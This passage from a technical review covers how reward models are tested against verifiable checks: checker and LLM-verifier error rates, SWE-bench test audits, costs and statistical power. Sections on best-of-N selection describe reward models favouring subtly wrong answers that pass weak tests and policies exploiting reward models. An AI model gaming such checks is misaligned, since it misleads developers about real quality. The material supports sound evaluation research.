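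A checker's configuration matters as much as the choice of checker. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning, so every rejection is a false fail. Four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these rewrites. Two were settings of the same library, and they disagreed on about half of the rewrites. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the false fails under the library's default setting. Policies don't produce such variants as often as Xin did, so these figures aren't error rates for ordinary answers. Xin also found that one checker falsely passes near misses when the right answer is large, because its tolerance grows with the size of the number.

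For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues considered automatic answer extraction too brittle to rely on. They used majority voting to find suitable maths prompts, then checked all 183 items by hand.

### Language models as verifiers

A language model that sees the reference answer can recognise a right answer in an unexpected format, but it can also accept a wrong one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports errors for a rule-based checker and a language model on 500 MATH answers. The rule-based checker made 52 false fails and no false passes, while the language model made 81 false fails and 168 false passes. Since the language model rejected 81 right answers, at most 419 of the 500 were wrong, so it passed at least 40% of the wrong answers.

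Stronger models verify answers much more accurately. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,000 answers, half of them right, each labelled by at least two people. The paper also includes a harder set of 1,000 answers on which five language models had split three to two. The table shows the percentage of answers on which each verifier agreed with the human labels.

| Verifier | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Text | Harder set |
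|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rules) | 85.6 | 75.6 | 55.0 | 51.6 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 88.8 | 77.8 | 88.4 | 78.0 | 54.7 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 90.2 | 96.8 | 90.8 | 72.6 |
| CompassVerifier-32B (trained to verify) | 94.2 | 89.8 | 96.8 | 89.4 | 87.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.0 | 94.8 | 99.2 | 91.4 | 87.9 |

Math-Verify is a maths parser, so its near-chance results on multiple choice and text mainly show that it is the wrong tool for them. On the harder set, 70.9% of the answers are wrong, so a verifier that rejected everything would score 70.9%, and GPT-4o scores only slightly higher.

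Much of the language models' accuracy comes from having the reference answer. Without it, Qwen3-32B's accuracy dropped from 95.8% to 78.9% on the main set. A language model without the reference answer is doing the same task as a reward model, and its verdicts are no longer a good standard for judging reward models.

*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on solutions to college-level science and engineering problems, using 2,530 solutions labelled by 18 experts. The test set included only solutions on which one language model gave inconsistent verdicts over eight attempts, so the error rates are higher than on ordinary solutions. The best verifiers judged about 92% of the final answers correctly, compared with 67.7% for Math-Verify.

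PRIME also has a stricter label, which counts a solution as correct only if both the final answer and the derivation are right. CompassVerifier-32B was 88.7% accurate on final answers but only 73.3% accurate by the stricter label, compared with 88.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The stricter score is the better basis for choosing a verifier when the derivation matters. In a separate sample of responses to 2,500 prompts, 17% had a correct final answer but a flawed derivation.

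### Unit tests

A unit test checks a program only on the inputs the test's author thought of. In 2023, the EvalPlus project expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, 80-fold. Gupta and Joshi report that pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%.

Extended tests have errors too. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, the original tests for MBPP accepted 15.3% of a base model's programs that extended tests rejected, but on inspection only about half of these programs were wrong. PPE's six bad cells all came from MBPP-Plus, an extended version of MBPP, so some of the well-presented programs that reward models overrated there may have been right. False fails could hardly explain all of a 17-point fall, but a hand check of the highest-scoring failures would show how much of it is real.

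Recent audits have focused on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real Python projects in which a language model must fix a reported issue. Its tests come from the developers' own fixes. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests, corrected the program that reads the test results, and found 169 wrong patches that had passed. These corrections changed 11 of the leaderboard's 45 rankings. In *SWE-ABS* (2026), Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote stronger tests and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 systems, or about one in five.

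The same benchmark also rejects correct solutions. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. Most of the flawed tests required a particular implementation or checked for features that the description never mentioned. OpenAI picked problems that models often fail, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole set. But even if every other problem were sound, about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems would be flawed.

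OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve found that SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected right ones 24% of the time. If these are the rates a and b, a true 10-point gap would appear as less than 7 points. Datacurve found far lower rates, 0.3% and 1.1%, for its own benchmark, DeepSWE. The comparison needs independent confirmation because Datacurve was evaluating its own benchmark and used a language model as the judge.

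### Instruction checks and agent tasks

A program can reliably find a forbidden letter, but an answer can avoid the letter and still be useless. For the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues therefore combined programs with a manual check that obeying the constraint hadn't spoiled the answer. They give no error rate for the programs. IFEval scores measure only whether the chosen answer obeys the constraints, so a reward model that prefers a helpful answer with one broken constraint fails the prompt, even though some users would agree with its choice.

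Agent tasks, in which a language model operates software and produces files, need longer and more complicated verifiers. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports on 603 verifiers that coding models wrote for Scale AI's training tasks. Every one gave full marks to the reference solution. The team then corrupted the most important number in the finished document for each of 38 tasks. None of the 38 verifiers failed the corrupted document. Twenty-five gave it full marks, and the other 13 detected the error but lowered the score by at most 10.7%, because they averaged that check with many minor ones.

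A judge model wasn't a simple replacement. When it graded three identical copies of one output, it returned scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175.

Verifier errors are common in published agent benchmarks too. *Veritas* (2026) examined the verifiers for 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam. For 27 of the tasks, it found a wrong solution that passed or a right one that failed, and confirmed the error by running the verifier. About a third of the verifiers therefore have a known flaw, but the share of ordinary answers they mislabel can be much lower.

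### Errors that depend on the pick

Verifier errors can reverse the ranking of two reward models when they affect one model differently from the other. Suppose the verifier wrongly fails 10% of each model's correct picks, but the first model tends to pick wrong answers that the verifier passes. The first model can then rank higher even if it picks fewer correct answers.

| | Reward model X | Reward model Y |
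|---|---|---|
| Right picks | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Share of wrong picks that pass | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Right picks that pass | 0.630 | 0.648 |
| Wrong picks that pass | 0.090 | 0.014 |
| Measured value | 0.72 | 0.66 |

X is two points worse than Y but appears six points better. Collecting more prompts would only make the tester more confident in the wrong ranking.

The ranking also changed on SWE-bench Verified, which compares coding agents rather than reward models, when Yu and colleagues applied stronger tests. The leading agent's success rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place, while the runner-up's fell from 77.4% to 65.4%, which put it first. If the stronger tests are right, the original tests passed 44% of the original leader's wrong patches (16.6 of 37.8 points) and 35% of the runner-up's (12.0 of 34.6 points). These percentages are estimates because the stronger tests may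 also reject some correct patches.

Selection at large N can make unequal errors worse. Nearly all the picks then come from the top of the ranking, and a wrong answer gets there by looking right. Nearly correct programs can impress a reward model and also slip through weak tests. Suppose half of a policy's answers to a coding prompt are right, 40% are plainly wrong, and 10% are wrong but pass the tests. A reward model puts the plainly wrong answers at the bottom and the subtly wrong ones at the top:

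| N | Picks that are right | Picks that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.999 |
| 32 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The measured curve rises smoothly towards 1 while nearly all the picks become wrong. The weak verifier completely hides this severe overoptimization, as a gold reward model with shared biases can.

False fails can make a reward model look worse than it is. If the model prefers a format that the checker can't read, its measured pass rate falls as N grows, even though its picks are still correct. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports that false fails are often the more frequent error in practice. An audit of one set of verifiers in the paper found 24 defects that caused false fails and two that caused false passes. But the paper warns that false passes are the kind of error that can limit what repeated sampling achieves.

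### Lucky guesses

A policy that guesses on a multiple-choice question still picks the right letter some of the time. If a policy can solve 20% of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest, it gets 20% + 80%/4 = 40% right, so half of its right answers are lucky guesses. PPE's filter keeps most of the prompts on which a policy guesses this way.

A lucky guess on a multiple-choice question isn't a false pass if the tester only wants the right letter. But when the passing answers are guesses, their reasoning is no better than the reasoning in the failing ones. A reward model that judges reasoning well then has no basis for choosing between them, while one that happens to have learned the answer can pick the right letter every time. The test therefore measures the reward model's knowledge more than its ability to assess an argument. Asking the same question without the options removes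 most lucky guesses, but it requires a verifier that can match free-form answers.

### Leaked problems

A reward model can also pick a right answer because its training data contained the problem. Developers build reward models from language models, whose training data often includes public benchmarks. OpenAI had GPT-5 probe three language models from different companies and found that each could reproduce details of some SWE-bench Verified tasks or their official fixes.

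MATH has leaked into some models much more than into others. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which models were given the first 60% of each problem in a 500-problem set. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. Many strong maths reward models, including Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, come from the Qwen family, so memorization could explain part of their lead over Llama-based ones on MATH. These figures are for language models and don't show how much leakage improves a reward model's picks.

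Checking the picks by hand won't reveal leakage, because an answer picked from memory is still correct. New prompts protect against leakage better. About 70% of RewardBench 2's prompts are previously unreleased questions from chatbot users, and Malik and colleagues checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common benchmarks. The verified part of PPE reuses published questions, so a tester who relies on PPE could write a few dozen new problems of similar difficulty and see whether the reward models rank in the same order.

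### Stronger tests, second verifiers and hand checks

Yu and colleagues strengthened the SWE-bench tests by first writing tests for relevant code that the original tests never ran. They then had a language model write plausible but wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to catch them. They also loosened tests that rejected correct alternative solutions. That last step is necessary because tests written by language models can reject correct code. In an audit cited by Gupta and Joshi, 61.9% of such repair tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. In the MBPP study, fixing only the 18 worst test sets removed about half of the false passes.

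*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) sets a good rule for such audits by counting no error on judgement alone. To show that a test is too strict, an agent must write a fix that follows the task description and fails the test. To catch false passes, Shi and colleagues recommend testing a verifier before using it, by corrupting a correct answer and confirming that the corrupted answer fails. They also recommend failing the whole document for an error in a key fact, so that an average can't hide the error.

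A second verifier can reduce false fails in maths. Huang and colleagues used a language model to recheck only the answers that the rules rejected. This raised the pass rate of right answers by about three percentage points, and over 98% of passing answers were still right. But wrong answers also get a second chance to pass. Suppose the rules have a false-pass rate of a = 0.01 and a false-fail rate of b = 0.14, and the language model has a = 0.05 and b = 0.30 on the answers it receives. Together they have b = 0.14 × 0.30 = 0.042 and a = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 0.06. False fails drop by more than two thirds, but false passes become about six times as common.

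The second verifier should make different mistakes from the first and from the reward models under test. Adding more language models may not achieve this. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine judge models made such similar errors that they were worth about two independent votes.

Hand checks deal most directly with errors that depend on the pick. The tester reads a random sample of each reward model's passing picks and a random sample of its failing picks, and then corrects the measured value:

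corrected value = (share that pass × share of passes that are right) + (share that fail × share of fails that are right)

For reward model X, 72% of picks pass the verifier and 87.5% of those are right, while 28% fail and 25% of those are right. The corrected score is 0.63 + 0.07 = 0.70. The same calculation gives 0.72 for Y, which restores the true order. Each reward model must have its own audit sample, since pooling them would mean assuming that the error rates are equal. A tester comparing two reward models can skip every prompt on which both picked the same answer, because a wrong label there affects both scores equally.

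## What each test costs and how small a difference it can detect

Hand checks can correct biased labels, but every comparison of two reward models also has random error, which shrinks as the tester adds prompts. Of the tests described so far, the shortest takes a few minutes of computing for each reward model, and the longest would take a month on a single graphics processor (GPU).

| Test | Answers scored per reward model | New sampling | Policy training | What it detects | What it misses |
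|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 5,970 | none | none | misranked pairs, including in chat and safety | errors on the developer's own policy's answers |
| RewardBench 2 | about 7,500 | none | none | overrating any of three wrong answers | overrated answers too rare to appear among four |
| PPE, checkable part | 81,760 | none | none | best-of-N curves that fall by N = 32 | faults that appear at larger N or with newer policies |
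| γ, up to N = 1,024 | over 500,000 | 1,024 answers to each of 500 problems | none | gaps between the score curve and the accuracy curve | answers the policy gives only after training |
| DPO, then human votes | 128,000 | 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts | one run per reward model | whether users prefer the trained policy | flaws that only show when the reward model scores new answers |
| PPO | every answer sampled in training | throughout each run | one run per reward model | a policy learning to exploit the reward model | whether the reward model or the training setup caused a bad result |

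### One-off costs and costs per reward model

Researchers can sample and verify a pool of candidate answers once and reuse it, but each reward model they test must score the whole pool. Testing 100 reward models on PPE takes 8.2 million scores but no answers beyond the 81,760 that Frick and colleagues stored. Scoring an answer also takes less compute than generating one, because an ordinary reward model processes a finished answer in one pass, while a policy generates it token by token.

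Malik and colleagues report that scoring RewardBench 2 takes about 8 minutes with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 30 minutes with a 70-billion-parameter one. PPE would take an hour and a half and γ about nine hours at the smaller model's speed, if their answers were of similar length. Each of the team's PPO runs took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. If the 8 minutes were on one GPU, as their totals suggest, one PPO run uses as much GPU time as testing over 5,000 reward models of the smaller size on RewardBench 2.

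The computing power these tests need limits what research teams can try. Kim and colleagues didn't have enough to run PPO with all 14 of their reward models. Their small benchmark, with three right and three wrong answers per problem, closely predicted γ and needs about 3,000 scores, while computing γ itself takes 512,000.

A stored pool gets less useful with age because newer policies make different mistakes. PPE's answers come from four language models released in 2024. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, found that a judge model trained on a policy's own answers was more useful for training that policy than either a judge trained on other answers or a larger judge with no such training. Skill at judging one model's answers may therefore carry over only partly to another's. Replacing one of PPE's benchmarks for one new policy takes 500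 × 32 = 16,000 new answers. The tester must then rescore every reward model, since results on the old and new pools aren't comparable.

### Judges that compare answers

Language models prompted as judges are harder to use in a best-of-N test because their ratings often tie. Comparing answers directly avoids most ties but takes more work.

Comparing every pair among 32 answers takes 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 comparisons. A knockout tournament takes 31, because each comparison eliminates one answer. Over PPE's 2,555 prompts, comparing every pair takes about 1.27 million comparisons, and the tournament takes about 79,000. Frick and colleagues used only five pairs per prompt, or 12,775 comparisons, which give a pairwise accuracy but no curve.

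A knockout with a random draw gives part of the curve, because each first-round winner is the judge's pick from two random answers, each second-round winner is its pick from four, and so on. The winners' pass rates in successive rounds estimate V_2, V_4, V_8, V_16 and V_32. The estimates get noisier in later rounds, since each prompt supplies 16 picks at N = 2 but only one at N = 32. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the winner depends on the draw.

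A judge can also read a whole list and name the best answer. *GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) did this with the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Picking from 64 answers takes 63 pairwise comparisons in six rounds, but only five comparisons in two rounds if the judge reads up to 16 answers at a time. Group size is limited by how much text the model can process, which for QwQ-32B is 40,960 tokens, including its own reasoning. *GenSelect* used summaries of the solutions, which save space, after early tests showed no significant benefit from the full reasoning.

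On 256 competition problems, accuracy stayed between 72.1% and 72.6% for groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 solutions, so the method that needs less compute showed no measurable loss of accuracy. Accuracy was 69.1% when the same model judged each solution separately and 68.4% with majority voting. A three-point lead is about eight problems, which may not be enough to rule out chance.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

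Suppose two reward models pick from the same pools. On most prompts both picks pass or both fail, and those prompts say nothing about which model is better. Let d be the share of prompts on which the outcomes differ, and δ the true gap between the two pass rates. The number of prompts needed is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ² ≈ 7.85 × d / δ²

The 1.96 sets the risk of declaring a difference between equally good models at 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of size δ (80% power). The difference on one prompt is 1, 0 or −1, and its variance is d − δ². The formula is a special case of the one for paired comparisons that Miller (2024) recommends for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

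If the outcomes differ on 15% of prompts, 500 prompts can detect a gap of about 5 points, and a 2-point gap needs about 2,900:

| True gap | Outcomes differ on 10% of prompts | 15% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 460 | 930 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 2,900 | 5,900 |
| 1 point | 7,800 | 11,800 | 23,500 |

Halving the gap a test must detect roughly quadruples the number of prompts it needs. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, similarly warns that a 2-point gap on a few thousand items is often within the noise.

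McNemar's test (1947) can check whether an observed difference is significant. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists it as the paired test for pass-or-fail outcomes. It uses only the prompts on which the two models' outcomes differ, which is 75 prompts when there are 500 in total and d = 15%. If one model's pick passes on 46 of those and the other's on 29, the statistic is (46 − 29)² / 75 = 3.85, just above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. A split of 45 to 30 would not be significant.

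Treating the two pass rates as if they came from different prompts loses most of this precision. With pass rates near 60%, an unpaired comparison needs about 1,500 prompts to detect a 5-point gap, while a paired one needs 460. Readers can make only the unpaired comparison when a leaderboard publishes just averages, but they can make the paired one using PPE's stored answers.

The 15% is an assumption that a tester should check in a small pilot. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the variance of the difference between two language models is usually about p(1 − p), where p is their accuracy. At 50% accuracy, d is about 25%. Two reward models should usually differ on fewer prompts, because they choose from the same answers.

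With d = 15%, the 256 problems in the GenSelect experiment can detect a gap of about 7 points, so the three-point lead over separate judging could well be due to chance. The 183 maths prompts in RewardBench 2 can detect a gap of 8 points. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in total, but its overall score gives equal weight to six subjects that range from 102 to 495 prompts. This makes the score about as precise as one from 1,300 equally weighted prompts, so it can detect a gap of about 3 points. The models ranked 8th to 15th in Malik and colleagues' results are within 1.4 points of one another, so their order is weak evidence of which is better.

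Human votes on trained chatbots are noisy too. Each Arena score in Frick and colleagues' experiment is uncertain by about 10 points. Two trained policies would have to be about 20 points apart for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At that gap, users prefer the higher-scoring policy in 53% of votes. These estimates don't include variation between training runs, because the team trained only one policy per reward model.

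#### Related prompts count for less

These calculations assume independent prompts. In PPE, the four policies' questions come from the same benchmarks, so the same question can appear up to four times, and a reward model that gets it wrong for one policy may get it wrong for the others too. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. The simplest remedy is to resample whole questions, keeping all versions of each together, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does for paraphrases.

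#### More answers don't replace more prompts

Sampling hundreds of answers per prompt can't fully make up for having only 500 prompts. Extra answers reduce the noise from sampling the policy's answers, but not the noise from choosing the prompts. A reward model that is good at geometry will look good on a set with many geometry problems, however many times the policy answers them.

In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap between two language models from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, unlimited answers per question would reduce it only to 6.6 points. Using five times as many questions, with one answer each, would reduce it to about 6 points and require half as many answers in total as ten answers to each of the original questions.

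Wen and colleagues' advice to add answers before prompts applies to tests that start with two answers per prompt, so it doesn't contradict this. In such a test, two more answers to the same prompt raise the number of pairs from one to six, while a second prompt with two answers adds only one pair. Extra answers stop helping once most of the noise comes from differences between prompts.

### Prompts that carry no information

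A pool in which every answer passes or every answer fails can't distinguish between reward models, so PPE contains none. If each of K answers to a prompt passes with probability p, the chance of such a pool is p^K + (1 − p)^K. At K = 32, a policy that solves the prompt 90% of the time produces a mixed pool 97% of the time. The chance of a mixed pool drops to 28% at a solve rate of 99%, and to 3% at 99.9%.

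Detecting a 5-point difference between two reward models on mixed prompts takes about 460 mixed prompts if the models' outcomes differ on 15% of them, however many other prompts the benchmark has. If only a tenth of the benchmark's prompts are mixed, the tester has to sample answers to about 4,600 prompts to find that many, which is more than three times the size of GSM8K's test set. As policies improve, fewer prompts are mixed, so sampling costs more even if the price of each answer stays the same.

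Malik and colleagues first tried Tulu 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct as policies for their best-of-16 experiment. So many of the 16 answers were right that reward models' results on one task no longer correlated with their results on another, so the team switched to the weaker Tulu 3 8B SFT. A weaker policy keeps an old benchmark usable for comparing reward models, but it means testing them on mistakes that a current policy may no longer make.

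### Which checkable benchmarks still leave room

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and classed nearly half as saturated, meaning they no longer reliably separate the best models. Older benchmarks were more often saturated. Keeping test questions private made little difference, but expert-curated benchmarks lasted longer.

The share of benchmarks counted as saturated depends heavily on one choice of method. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the study replaced each benchmark's size with its square root, so 500 questions count as about 22 and the error margin becomes nearly five times as wide. When the full size was used instead, only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same saturation level on the five-level scale, although their order hardly changed. The study is therefore more useful for ranking benchmarks by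 saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

In late 2026, GSM8K is nearly useless for testing reward models with a strong policy. Even with policies from 2024, majority voting was within three points of the oracle ceiling. AIME 2024 is little better. In Toshniwal and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1-0528, a model from May 2025, solved 93.3% of it by majority vote, leaving two of the 30 problems unsolved. On problems from the Harvard–MIT competitions of 2024 and 2025, the same model got 67.5% with single answers and 82.1% by majority vote, so a reward model had more room to improve the score.

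A better candidate is PrincipiaBench, which Aggarwal and colleagues released in 2026. It has 2,558 problems in mathematics, physics and engineering whose answers are equations, matrices, sets and similar objects. OpenAI's o3 scored 62.9% on it and 85.6% on AIME 2024, while Qwen3-235B scored 55.6% and 83.3%. If most of its prompts were mixed, it would be large enough to detect gaps of 2 to 3 points. A language model has to verify its answers, which adds to the one-off cost. On 168 answers where o3, used as the verifier, disagreed with the rule-based checker Math-Verify, o3 was right 94% of the time.

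Both of those scores come from 2025 models, and the strongest policies are now considerably better. A low score doesn't guarantee mixed prompts either, because a policy with 60% accuracy might always solve the same 60% of the problems. Before building a full pool, a developer can sample eight answers to each of 100 prompts and count how many prompts are mixed.

Small benchmarks can detect only large differences, even when their tasks are very hard. Wang notes that many agent benchmarks have fewer than 1,000 tasks, and Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100. With 100 mixed prompts and d = 15%, the smallest gap a test can detect is about 10 points.

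### Choosing a test for each decision

A static benchmark such as RewardBench 2 is good enough for screening many reward models. Scoring 100 8-billion-parameter models takes about 13 GPU-hours. Malik and colleagues tested 17 reward models on both RewardBench 2 and the checkable part of PPE, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.95. The correlation is about 0.81 without three deliberately bad models trained on flipped labels. A developer can safely drop the models at the bottom but should keep everything within about 3 points of the cutoff. Rescoring the remaining models on PPE's pools would then show which ones have curves that fall as N increases.

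To choose N for deployment, a developer needs a pool of answers from the policy they will use, on prompts like those their users send, with more answers per prompt than the largest N being considered. No public benchmark can replace this, since the same reward model can improve results on one policy's programs and worsen them on another's. Small gains at large N are almost impossible to confirm. The best-of-N curve in *Diffusion Reward Models* rose by a quarter of a point from N = 16 to N = 32. If outcomes at those two values of N differed on 10% of prompts, detecting that gain would take more than 100,000 prompts. Since doubling N doubles the compute needed for every answer, it makes sense to take the smallest N whose result is close to the best.

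To choose a reward model for training, the developer has to train policies. Stored pools can first narrow the candidates to two or three, preferably ones built on the same base model as the policy. Short training runs can then show whether verified accuracy keeps rising along with the reward. Two full PPO runs for each of three finalists would take about 4,600 GPU-hours at Malik and colleagues' scale, roughly 350 times as many as screening all 100 candidates. The second run is worth doing because, with only one run each, the developer can't tell a better reward model from a luckier run.
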